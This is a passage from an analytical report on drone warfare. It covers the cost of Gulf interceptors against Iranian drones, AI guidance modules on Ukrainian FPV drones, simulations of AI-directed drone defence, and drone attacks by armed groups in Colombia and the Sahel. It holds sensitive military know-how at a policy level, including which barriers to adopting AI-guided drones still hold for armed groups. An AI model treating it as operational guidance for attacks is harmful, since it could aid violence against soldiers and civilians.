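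At the price CSIS uses, Iran's 2,000 drones cost about $70 million, against $4.2 billion for the Patriots fired. That 60 to 1 ratio is misleading because many of the Patriots must have been fired at ballistic missiles. Iran had launched 500 of these by 4 March, and firing two Patriots at each would have used 1,000, more than the total fired. But some of the ballistic missiles were aimed at Israel, and other systems stopped some of the rest, which left Patriots to use against drones. *Fences Not F-35s* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Ukrainian advisers said Gulf crews had fired "thoughtlessly", using several of their best missiles on a single drone. Nobody has published how many Patriots were fired at drones.

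Every 100 Patriots that crews fired at drones cost $450 million. That adds about $346,000 to the average cost of the 1,300 drone kills that the four Gulf states claimed, and adds 10 to the cost-exchange ratio. If crews fired a fifth of the 943 Patriots at drones, the ratio was about 19 to 1 from Patriots alone, compared with my rough estimate of 3 to 6 for Ukraine in 2024. The published ratios of 100 to 1 and 230 to 1 that Roberts cites describe one or two Patriots fired at one Shahed, and the average was certainly lower.

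Crews also used cheaper weapons, though some were not much cheaper. Fighter pilots shot down drones with air-to-air missiles, and Emirati helicopter crews shot down Shaheds. The UAE's South Korean-made missile batteries fired about 60 missiles at perhaps 30 targets and stopped all but one, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf.

The Gulf states had used about 80 per cent of their PAC-3s after five weeks, according to the Moshe Dayan Center, an Israeli research institute. American forces used about 1,200 PAC-3s and 200 interceptors for THAAD (a system built to stop ballistic missiles at high altitude), close to half of the pre-war stock of each (JINSA's *July 2026 Munitions Report* (2026)). Gulf orders for replacements wait behind American ones on the same production line, which FPRI expects to delay them by six to twelve months.

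### What got through

The weapons that got through did more damage than the interception rate suggests. FPRI lists an early-warning radar in Qatar, several THAAD radars and a tactical radar in Bahrain among the losses up to 10 March. Roberts also reports damage to a radar aircraft and five refuelling tankers at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. With fewer radars, crews could not track targets as well, so they fired more interceptors at each one. Kuwaiti forces mistook three American F-15E fighters for attackers and shot them down. CSIS puts that loss at $309 million, enough to buy about 8,800 Shaheds.

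Iran also hit hotels, ports and energy sites, and a drone strike on 11 March set fire to oil storage tanks at Salalah in Oman (Al-Mohanadi 2026, *Gulf states can contain the threat from Iran and Israel*). In the UAE, six people had died by 11 March and 227 had been injured by early May. Few reports separate the damage done by drones from the damage done by missiles, so the $500,000 per drone cannot be compared with the value of what the drones destroyed. But some targets, such as a billion-dollar radar, were plainly worth a $4.5 million Patriot missile, and Mitchell's objection to cost ratios is most convincing in such cases.

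Drone launches fell by about 83 per cent after the fifth day and missile launches by 90 per cent. Roberts reports that hit rates rose as launches fell, and gives three possible reasons: American and Israeli bombing left Iran able to launch only small salvos, Iran turned to poorly defended civilian sites, or Iran was deliberately wearing down the stock of interceptors. He thinks the evidence is not yet enough to distinguish between them. If bombing caused most of the fall in launches, the Gulf had a defence that Ukraine mostly lacks, because Russia builds its Shaheds far from the border. Cost-exchange ratios leave out the cost of that bombing.

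### Why rich defenders had only missiles

Roberts blames habits that built up over decades. The American guarantee of protection made it less urgent for Gulf rulers to work out what their own forces needed. Their militaries copied American forces and bought what America sells, and a THAAD battery carried prestige that a gun or a fence did not. In late January 2026, a month before the war, the US government told Congress of a possible sale of 730 PAC-3s to Saudi Arabia for $9 billion (HSToday's *The Gulf's Military Transformation*). That is more than a year's production. The missiles were a reasonable purchase for a country within range of Iran's ballistic missiles, but there were too few lower-tier defences to go with them.

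The Gulf states had looked for cheaper systems before the war. According to the newsletter Missile Matters, they and the United States wanted dedicated defences against drones, but buying them took too long. Some countries had even sold suitable weapons. In 2023 Germany and the United States bought 60 Gepards from Jordan and 15 from Qatar for Ukraine.

Ukraine had also warned its allies. In *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026), Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, says he had been telling officials for years that Shaheds would come to other countries. The Gulf states had four years to copy Ukraine's gun crews but less time to copy its interceptor drones, which became a large part of Ukraine's defence only in the second half of 2025, when Ukraine was running out of missiles. The Gulf states, by contrast, had full missile stocks until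 the first week of March.

Spending could not quickly produce trained crews either. Forces News points out that Ukraine can train an interceptor team in a few weeks because most recruits already have combat experience, which crews in Qatar, Jordan or Saudi Arabia lack. The smaller Gulf states also have much less territory than Ukraine over which to track an incoming drone.

### Buying the Ukrainian method

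By 20 March, Ukrainian specialists were already working in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Jordan (Fortune, 2026). According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Specialists Shoot Down Multiple Shahed Drones in the Middle East*, President Zelensky put their number at 228, and they had shot down several Shaheds with interceptor drones in one of the countries. Manufacturers told the BBC that buyers in the region wanted tens of thousands of interceptors and would pay more than Ukraine does.

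Ukraine was much slower to supply the drones themselves. A spokesman for General Cherry, a Ukrainian drone maker, said the company could be ready to help within days (Fortune), but Ukraine was not exporting weapons. In early March its security service warned manufacturers in writing that they could be prosecuted for selling to the Middle East, and export applications were "on hold". Zelensky wanted something in return, preferably Patriot missiles. Kyiv also reportedly asked Qatar for 12 used Mirage fighters. The Moshe Dayan Center found that by July Ukraine had signed several memoranda with Gulf governments, none of them financially binding.

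The Gulf states went back to their usual suppliers. Semafor's *Gulf states are rearming rapidly as Iran war reignites* (2026) cites a count of at least 20 major purchases and deployments since March, including Qatari Patriots. In August, six months after the first raid, American and Indian firms were still racing to build a $5,000 interceptor (Stephen, in *Iran war's new defence lesson*).

### Had the cost curve flipped?

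In May Cooper told the Senate that the United States had "flipped the cost curve in many ways", according to the Washington Examiner's *US has 'flipped the cost curve' in countering Iranian drones*. He supported this with three points that need to be checked separately.

One possibility is that American forces have stopped using expensive missiles against drones. Earlier in the war, Cooper said that they used to shoot down a $50,000 drone with a $2 million missile, but now spent "a lot of time" shooting down $100,000 drones with $10,000 weapons (TWZ). On those figures, the ratio of weapon cost to drone cost fell from 40 to 1 to 0.1 to 1. If only one shot in three hits, the ratio is still 0.3 to 1, or about 0.9 to 1 against a $35,000 Shahed. This explanation is plausible, since American forces have cheaper weapons such as Coyote, a small interceptor built to destroy drones, and a laser-guided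 rocket fired from aircraft. But Cooper would not name the weapons he meant, and Central Command has not published how many drones each type destroyed.

Iran's drones have also become more expensive, according to Cooper, who said that jet-powered models with better sensors had replaced the $35,000 drone. Binnie, in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports this as Cooper's view, without independent evidence. Even if Cooper is right, the higher price would improve the cost ratio in practice only if the cheap weapons can still hit the new drones. Ukraine's interceptors mostly could not when Russia made the same change that summer.

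The United States now also attacks Iran with its own one-way attack drone, LUCAS, which costs a small fraction of what a Tomahawk cruise missile does. These attacks make Iran spend more on defence, but they do not lower the cost of protecting a base in Kuwait. Nobody has published what Iran fires at LUCAS.

Events in July count against the claim that cheap weapons were handling the drones everywhere. In *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse (2026)), an anonymous American official said that Iran had overwhelmed American defences with a mix of drones and ballistic missiles. Attacks on 17 and 18 July killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The official also said that interceptors were so scarce that US forces were not shooting down every missile and drone, and let a missile through when they judged that it threatened no American lives. If cheap weapons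 could stop the drones, a shortage of Patriots would be no reason to let any past. The official may have been speaking mainly about missiles, but Cooper himself asked the House for more electronic warfare and for help keeping drone defences up to date, because tactics change so quickly (Defense One (2026)).

CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the American stock in July at under 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors. It judged that interception rates were high and that Iran's attacks had not reduced American operations. The evidence suggests that American crews now destroy many drones for less than the drones cost, but that this has not solved the interceptor shortage, which comes mostly from intercepting ballistic missiles. There is no published evidence that the Gulf states' defences now cost less than the drones they destroy.

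### How fast each side copied the other

States copied cheap attack drones quickly once they decided to. The Pentagon presented its version, LUCAS, in July 2025 and used it in combat when the war began less than eight months later. Drone technology has also flowed back to Iran from Russia. According to CSIS, debris in the UAE suggests that Iran fired at least one Russian-built Geran-2 with Russian improvements to its navigation. These countries all have arms industries, so their speed is weak evidence of what an actor with few resources could do.

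Interceptor drones took longer to spread than Shaheds, although they cost less and are no harder to build. Ukraine's interceptors depend on sensors, software and crews, and CSIS says they also need reliable communications, integration with the wider air defence, and constant updates. A Shahed's launch crew needs little of that because it can choose the time and target, while the defender has to be ready at every site each night. Part of the delay was political. Ukraine's factories were ready to sell interceptors, but its export ban and its wish for Patriots in exchange held up sales.

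The quickest improvement required no new weapons. By the second week of the war, Gulf crews had begun to ration their missiles and distinguish drones from more dangerous threats, partly on Ukrainian advice. The Emirati helicopters were already available.

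## AI guidance modules on small drones

The Gulf states could not quickly buy trained crews, and Ukraine's defence depends on tens of thousands of drone pilots. The prediction that almost anyone will be able to launch cheap attacks assumes that AI removes this need for skill. Small drones are a good test of this assumption because Ukrainian companies now sell an add-on computer, usually for less than $100, that flies the last part of an attack in place of the pilot.

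### What the software does

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which Kateryna Bondar published in March 2025, describes the main uses of software on Ukrainian drones. Object recognition marks vehicles, guns and people in the camera image, and its average range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. Once a pilot has selected a target, terminal guidance steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if the radio link fails. Navigation software compares the camera's view with stored maps and satellite images, so the drone can find its way without a satellite signal.

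According to Steckler, camera navigation works best on aircraft that fly high, because many satellite images are available to compare with the camera's view. No similar images exist for an FPV drone flying low over a field, so this function mainly helps long-range drones. He also notes that American weapons have had all these functions for decades. The functions have now become cheap enough to put on a drone that flies only once.

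A person still launches the drone, flies it to the area, finds a target and decides to attack it. Long-range drones need many more people. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian model, reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that before each mission he gets a plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he does not know. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but the final approach is mostly manual.

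CSIS and Steckler seem to disagree about how much skill a pilot needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot takes roughly three months to become minimally effective, and an analyst he cites thinks that at least 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Half an hour is probably enough to learn how to switch the software on once a target is on the screen, but a pilot still has to fly the drone close enough to see the target. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that half an hour of training is not enough.

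### Where the 70 to 80 per cent comes from

The best-known figure about AI on drones comes from the CSIS paper, which says that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Steckler and Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* both repeat it.

Bondar supports the figure with interviews rather than a trial. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and wrote that interviewees from several military organisations and companies "agreed that these figures are correct". She does not give a sortie count or compare drones with and without the software against similar targets. Some of the people who confirmed the figures work for companies in the industry.

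The gain depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Jajcay's team, at 43 per cent, was in the second group. Software that hits 75 per cent of the time would raise an ordinary pilot's success rate at least fivefold, but would less than double that of Jajcay's team. If these figures are right, the software helps the least skilled pilots most, which is the assumption behind the prediction.

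CSIS puts the improvement at "three to four times", but its own ranges support that only for a pilot who starts at 20 per cent. For one who starts at 10 per cent, the rise would be seven- or eightfold. In a profile by the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, claims a two- to fourfold improvement. It claimed a two- to fivefold improvement in DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025).

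The two percentages may also measure different things. The 10 to 15 per cent covers whole missions, including drones lost on the way, while the 70 to 80 per cent may cover only flights in which the software took over. If so, and if half of the drones are lost before that point, a 75 per cent success rate for the rest is only 37.5 per cent of all the drones launched, a rate that a good pilot can match by hand.

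CSIS says that Ukrainian forces expect the software to bring the drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so that it will probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak point. Since a modified armoured vehicle can, by Watling's account, survive 10 to 15 hits, more hits may not destroy many more tanks.

In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features out of nearly 2 million, or about one in 200, so Bondar's interviewees were judging from limited experience. In September 2025 The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, announced mass production of drones with terminal guidance. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, expected most front-line drones to have similar systems within six to nine months. But verified strikes per FPV delivered, a rough measure based on national totals, fell in early 2026. Stockpiling, dispersed Russian troops or late deliveries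 of modules may explain part of the fall, but a fivefold improvement across most of the force would probably still have been visible in the totals.

### What a guided hit costs

Steckler's figure of $300 per drone for a guidance module is the price of a different product, a device that helps pilots of interceptor drones spot Shaheds, according to the company profile in Ukraine's Arms Monitor that he cites. The company's FPV module cost $50 to $100 when CSIS asked, and roughly $70 according to the Kyiv Independent. Ukraine's Arms Monitor says the module adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone, or $50 to $100 on a $500 model.

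If *m* is the price of the module, the cost per target struck is

*C* = (*a* + *m*) / (1 − *q*)

The table shows the results for different prices and success rates. The row for Jajcay's team with a module assumes, for illustration, that the software saves half of the drones that would otherwise be lost to jamming and interference, and that these then succeed as often as the others.

| Case | Drone and module | Share that succeed | Cost per success |
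|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | $500 | 15% | $3,330 |
| Jajcay's team, no module | $500 | 43% | $1,160 |
| Jajcay's team, $70 module | $570 | 56% | $1,020 |
| CSIS success rate, $300 module | $800 | 75% | $1,070 |
| CSIS success rate, $70 module | $570 | 75% | $760 |
| The Fourth Law's own drone, by the maker's figures | $480 | 80% | $600 |

If CSIS is right, the cheap module cuts an ordinary pilot's cost per hit by more than three-quarters. The module is worth buying even if CSIS is badly wrong, because it only has to raise the success rate by a larger proportion than it raises the drone's price. A $70 module on a $500 drone would have to raise the rate from 15 to just over 17 per cent, or from 43 to 49 per cent. A $300 module would have to raise a good team's rate from 43 to 69 per cent, so the team might be better off without it.

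The time saved for crews is at least as important. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes for a sortie in the best conditions. At that pace, a hit takes on average 100 minutes of work with a 15 per cent success rate and 20 minutes with 75 per cent. CSIS reports that crews with the software often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which gives the enemy less time to find the crews.

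### What goes wrong

Most of the technical limits Steckler describes come from the drone's small size. The best object-detection models that run on small processors perform roughly 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions. Models that could reason about a scene, for instance to work out whether a vehicle is already a wreck, are far too slow. A larger processor and extra sensors would help, but a small expendable drone can spare little weight or power for them.

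Rain, dust and smoke make it harder for the software to detect targets, and it can also be deceived. In one test, US Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both armies in Ukraine use dummy weapons made of plywood or inflatable material. CSIS is more optimistic, saying that software can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that developers have to keep retraining the models as the enemy adapts.

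Retraining takes data. Waymo, the American driverless-car company, has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate, and it still uses remote staff to help them out of difficult situations. No army has anything comparable for a battlefield. Ukraine probably comes closest, since its defence ministry lets companies train models on its combat footage. A group that obtained a Ukrainian module would benefit from that footage at first but wouldn't receive the updates.

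Users have been less impressed than makers. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. Manufacturers had told CSIS that one widely used system could hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's government committee on AI, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic cables had turned out far more effective than AI. But at the jamming rate Jajcay saw, a fibre-optic drone cost about $1,460 per hit, more than a radio drone with a $70 AI module would, even if the module didn't make it any more likely to hit.

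### Autonomy and swarms in 2026

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded in mid-2025 that drones with machine vision did not meet that definition because they could not tell targets apart without human help. That October, Azhnyuk said that a one-off demonstration of full autonomy was already feasible but that mass deployment was "nowhere in sight".

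By January 2026, drones on both sides sometimes finished the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). This is terminal guidance, which falls short of full autonomy. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the same conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* discusses Bondar's later claim that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. The two accounts are compatible if such systems are still rare. A Ukrainian drone developer with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely.

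Machine vision has spread at about the same speed as fibre-optic control. Russia first used it on Lancets in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. Ukraine announced mass production of FPVs with terminal guidance 18 months later.

Swarming is less advanced. In a swarm, drones would divide the work among themselves so one crew could control many. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025. Steckler judged the technology immature and vulnerable to jamming, and every swarm he knew of still had at least one pilot in control. In January 2026 The Fourth Law told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that the term was "often overstated and overused" and in many cases meant simple coordination.

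Software from Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Serhii Kupriienko of Swarmer counts a group as a swarm only if each drone knows everything about the others and can decide for itself without a leader. By that definition, a raid by several hundred Shaheds is not a swarm. The number of missions shows little about how many of Swarmer's drones flew in groups that met the definition.

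### Eight barriers, and which of them bind an armed group

Steckler mainly examines why the US military has been slow to adopt AI, using autonomous drones as his test case, and sorts the causes into eight barriers. The right-hand column of the table applies these barriers to an armed group, which Steckler does not do.

| Barrier | An American example | An armed group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can carry only weak models, and useful data are scarce | Binds, since it has no research budget |
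| Cultural inertia | The Army spent about a decade pairing an old drone with helicopters, though crews began leaving it behind | Binds little |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme that promised thousands of drones by August 2025 had delivered hundreds | Does not bind |
| Political obstacles | Congress has blocked the Air Force's attempts to retire an ageing drone for over a decade | Binds little, unless it depends on a foreign state |
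| Industrial challenges | Limits on Chinese parts make components 100 times dearer, by one maker's account | Binds in part |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter flew within a year, then took six more to win approval | Binds little |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis because he was unsure of it | Binds |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait an hour for permission to fire | Binds only if its leaders want control |

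Steckler expects a total war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles to adoption first, then cultural ones after some early resistance. Technical problems, a lack of factories and the work of integration would remain. As Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would suggest, an armed group is in much the same position even without a total war, because it has few procedures to change.

The barriers that affect an armed group can be harder for it to overcome than for the Pentagon. It cannot fund research, so it needs someone else's finished product. The Fourth Law sells to governments and drone makers. Ukrainian companies also encrypt their software. CSIS reports that encryption slows copying far more than any protection for the hardware, which rivals reproduce within weeks. But the companies built much of their software from open-source vision models, which are available to everyone.

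Industrial capacity is a smaller obstacle. A group that wants a few dozen guided drones can use the Chinese parts that American weapons makers must avoid, and even Russia gets American processors for its drones on the grey market. The American company that makes LUCAS may have as few as 15 employees, although it had a $30 million contract.

Fitting a guidance module takes skilled work for each type of drone. CSIS describes one kit that took between several weeks and a month to fit to a new model. A group that flies only one model would face that delay once, but it would still need a pilot able to bring the drone close to the target.

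Unreliable software is also less likely to deter a group that does not care whom it hits. Steckler argues that armies have not adopted full autonomy at scale because humans still do better than the available systems and the consequences of failure are too serious. A group that deliberately attacks civilians would lose little if its software misidentified a bus as a troop carrier. The first heavy users of poor autonomous weapons could therefore be the least scrupulous groups, though they too would want to avoid hitting their own fighters or wasting scarce explosives.

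Software that does not run on drones spreads faster, even inside the Pentagon. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed in a day from under 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. Steckler considers this an increase in speed, not a new way of fighting, and notes that the bombing of Iran has struggled to achieve its aims.

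### Software on the defending side

Defenders have more reason than attackers to want guidance software, because their targets move faster. An interceptor that meets a Geran-5 head-on at full speed closes the last kilometre in about four seconds. CSIS puts the delay in an FPV pilot's signal at two to three seconds, so the pilot has almost no time to correct a mistake.

The Fourth Law's $300 device marks Shaheds in a thermal camera's picture, but the pilot still flies the drone. With the camera, the kit costs about $800. On a $3,000 interceptor that succeeds one time in three, the device pays for itself if it raises the success rate to 37 per cent. The whole kit would have to raise it to 42 per cent. The maker claims that the device recognises targets correctly about 80 per cent of the time, but that figure does not measure hits. Azhnyuk told the trade site Defence Express that finding and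 tracking the target is easier than steering, which gets harder as the speed rises.

He also told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors lacked the AI that the American Merops has. A Merops costs $15,000, so even if it never missed, it would cost more per kill than a $3,000 interceptor that hits one time in three, which works out to $9,000 per kill. Against a Shahed, AI improves the defender's cost-exchange ratio only if it adds little to the interceptor's price. Against a jet-powered drone worth $105,000 or more, an interceptor that could catch it would be good value even at the Merops price.

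The Fourth Law now has its own interceptor, and DroneXL (2026) reports that Axon, the American maker of Tasers, invested in the company in February. According to Laichter (2026), Ukraine said in December that an AI-guided interceptor had brought down a Geran-5 head-on. Interceptors normally attack from behind. This is Ukraine's own claim, and one interception isn't enough to establish a success rate. But Ukraine needs interceptions like this if cheap drones are to take over this work from its F-16s.

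AI could also decide which interceptor goes after which drone, although the evidence so far comes from simulations. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulates 50 drones attacking three sites of different value, defended by four weapons. Over hundreds of attacks, a model trained by trial and error to choose which drone to shoot next allowed less damage on average than hand-written rules. The attackers flew fixed routes and never adapted, so the result doesn't show how long the advantage would last against an enemy that does.

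In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), both sides used language models. Four simulated drones defended an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, over 900 runs with good and bad communications. In one version, a single commander model assigned all the tasks. In another, each drone's model helped it bid for tasks, and an auction settled conflicts. In a third, the drones chose tasks separately. In runs where no defender sent false reports, intruders entered the area 15 per cent of the time against the auction team, 32 per cent against the commander and 29 per cent against the separate drones.

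Lost messages, false reports or short radio range raised the central commander's failure rate by 10 to 18 percentage points, but changed the auction team's by no more than five. Relying on a central controller is therefore a risk, as Ukraine found when it lost Starlink. Giving a cheap model more freedom over its bids raised the failure rate by 38 points, while a stronger model with that freedom did as well as the cheap one with less. Both models often ignored intruders disguised as something harmless. A one-sentence warning beforehand cut the stronger model's mistakes from about 60 per cent of decisions to 25 per cent or less.

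The number of attackers mattered more than any of this. Intruders got in during 8 per cent of the runs with two attackers and 44 per cent of those with four. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) also found sharp thresholds when they simulated one swarm defending a site against another. The defence needs a minimum number of drones, which depends on the range and rate of fire of each side's weapons. These results give some support to Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that defending drones might one day fill the air around a target, but neither team tested its results on real drones.

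Ullah and colleagues also stopped the simulated clock while the models generated their answers. A typical answer took two seconds, but the simulation advanced only a tenth of a second. In two seconds, an interceptor and a Geran-5 flying head-on would get 500 metres closer to each other.

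## Armed groups with drones in Colombia, the Sahel and Myanmar

Armed groups took up drones years before guidance software was available to them. The Islamic State dropped small munitions from shop-bought drones in Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, and hundreds of groups have since used drones in attacks. The best known, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis, got much of their equipment from Iran. Groups in Colombia, the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara) and Myanmar have mostly had no such backer, so they are a better test of how far cheap drone attacks spread among groups with few resources.

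### The 469 groups

The broadest count comes from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which records political violence worldwide. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in an attack at least once in the past five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The 469 include insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels. In 2025, non-state groups flew drones in at least 17 countries.

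A group is on the list if it made at least one drone attack in five years, even if the drone hit nothing. The total shows how many groups have tried drones, and far fewer may be able to use them regularly.

ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but its own figures suggest that adoption slowed in 2025. That year 58 groups took up drones, which raised the total by 14 per cent, from 411 to 469. If the first 411 all started in the previous four years, about 103 groups took up drones each year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Most of the groups that wanted drones may already have had them, or some first attacks may not yet have come to light.

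The war in Myanmar may also account for a large share of the 469, because the resistance there consists of hundreds of separate armed groups, many of which fly drones. ACLED gave no breakdown by country.

### Colombia's competing counts

Colombia's armed groups fight the state and one another for the profits of drug trafficking and illegal mining. They include the ELN, a guerrilla army, and factions of FARC guerrillas who rejected that group's 2016 peace agreement. Armed groups first attacked with drones in 2018, according to ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026), but the attacks rose steeply only later. At least four organisations have tried to measure the increase.

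| Who counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 | – |
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 | – |
| Ombudsman, January to May | – | – | 49 | 121 |
| Ideas for Peace Foundation, January to September | – | – | about 166 | 323 |

The first two rows come from The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The ministry's figure of zero for 2023 is hard to believe, since ACLED found an attack that year and others had happened five years earlier. The ministry probably did not yet record drone attacks separately.

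ACLED's totals are lower partly because of how it counts. *The war from the sky* (2025), ACLED's study of Myanmar, explains in a note on method that ACLED counts several strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a firefight as battles. If drones hit a police station five times in an afternoon, ACLED records one event, while the ministry may record five attacks. The ministry's total was 1.6 times ACLED's in 2024 and 2.2 times in 2025, which is consistent with groups launching more drones at the same places. The ministry presumably also hears from its own units about attacks that no newspaper reports.

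Drone attacks multiplied by 5.5 between 2024 and 2025 on the ministry's figures and by 3.9 on ACLED's. They also spread from 12 to 41 of the country's roughly 1,100 municipalities. By 2025 almost all the major armed groups were thought to have armed drones. Most attacks hit police, soldiers or rival groups, but The Guardian reports a sharp rise in attacks affecting civilians.

Attacks kept increasing in 2026, but more slowly. The ombudsman, a state official who monitors human rights, counted about two and a half times as many between January and May as a year earlier. The Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, counted 323 in the first nine months, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. The Rio Times' *Drone Attacks Outpace Colombia’s Defences* (2026) reports 318 by 1 October, or one every 20 hours. The foundation's 323 is not comparable with the ministry's 333 for all of 2025,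 because the foundation counted far fewer attacks that year than the ministry did.

Attacks had been rising steeply for more than two years when President Abelardo de la Espriella took office on 7 August. He has described the increase as retaliation for his crackdown on the groups.

### How deadly the attacks are

The ombudsman's 121 attacks killed 21 people and injured 145, according to Confirmado's *Los ataques con drones han aumentado un 146 % en Colombia* (2026). That gives

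21 / 121 ≈ 0.17 deaths per attack

or about one death for every six attacks, and 1.2 injuries per attack. The true rate is probably lower, because an attack that hurts nobody is the easiest to miss. If the ombudsman recorded only half of the attacks and the rest killed no one, the rate was about one death in twelve.

A few attacks have been much worse than the average. In November drones killed four soldiers and wounded five on a patrol in Tibú, near the Venezuelan border. At the ombudsman's average rate, it would take about 23 attacks to kill four people. Days later an attack aimed at police in the city of Cúcuta wounded three civilians, including a baby.

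Nobody has published what Colombian groups pay for their drones or how many they lose, so the cost per target struck is unknown. Deaths also measure only part of the effect, because a group that wants police to stay inside their station can succeed without killing anyone.

### A shield without a contract

Colombia's main planned defence against drones was a National Anti-Drone Shield, which the previous government launched early in 2026 at an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. That government left office without buying anything under the plan, and The Rio Times reported in mid-November that the shield still had no contract. The new defence minister, Jorge Eduardo Mora, said there had been "no structured project, no secured funding, no technical feasibility". His government says it will look for a more effective way to buy defences.

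At the 2026 rate of about 430 attacks a year, a shield that lasted ten years would have cost roughly $420,000 per attack, whether or not it stopped the drone. That is hundreds of times the price of most commercial drones. The calculation favours the shield in one respect, because it assumes that the equipment would have covered every place the groups attacked, and they reached 29 more municipalities in 2025 than in 2024.

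The armed groups can buy what they want when they want it because they have no lengthy contracting process or oversight, Camilo Mendoza, a security consultant and retired air force major, told ABC News. In late November police raided what they called a drone and explosives factory in the southern city of Pasto, seizing three 3D printers and arresting five suspected members of the largest FARC faction. Mendoza thinks the groups have begun making drones because it has become harder to import them legally.

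Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would suggest this difference. A drone costs the state and the guerrillas about the same, but only the state has to change its procedures before it can respond.

### The Sahel: four groups and 245 strikes

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) lists 245 reported drone strikes by armed groups in seven African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. Four groups now fly armed drones there. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, was the first and has made the most strikes. The others are the FLA, a Tuareg separatist movement fighting in northern Mali, and two branches of the Islamic State.

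JNIM and the FLA have developed very differently. JNIM has shown no new capability for more than a year and relies mostly on drones that drop a munition and return, which conserves its supply. The FLA's predecessor made its first drone strike in July 2024, ten months after JNIM's. Within a year the FLA was using FPV drones against armoured vehicles. It has had fibre-optic drones since July 2025, three months after Ukrainian units began receiving them regularly.

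Pilots also improved quickly. Lyammouri and Milnes rated the pilot's skill as basic in 71 per cent of the 2024 strikes they could assess and as advanced in 3 per cent. In 2025 the shares were 43 and 16 per cent.

The largest attack came on 11 March 2026, when the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves at an army camp beside the airport in Gao. A Russian air-defence missile system reportedly shot down 12 of them, and satellite images the next day showed no major damage. Eighteen pilots flew the drones, although press reports called the attack a swarm.

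Lyammouri and Milnes use Ukrainian training data to estimate that the attack took 8,600 hours of training, about 180 practice drones and a wider team of some 54 people. At $500 each, the practice drones and the 25 used in the attack cost around $102,500. The training comes to about 480 hours per pilot, or twelve weeks of full-time work. Soldiers also told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs three months of training, but this is weak confirmation because both figures come from the same war. If the estimate is right, the drones cost less than the labour behind the attack, which did no visible damage.

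Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones holds these groups back more than a shortage of skill. The groups have demonstrated every advanced method at least once but use none in volume, because that would take an industry or a state sponsor, which they lack. The evidence is less clear, because a group with few good pilots would leave much the same record as a group with few good drones. When the FLA and JNIM seized parts of the city of Kidal in April 2026, the FLA's footage showed only four drone strikes, which Lyammouri and Milnes themselves attribute to too few operators and unreliable drones as well as limited supplies.

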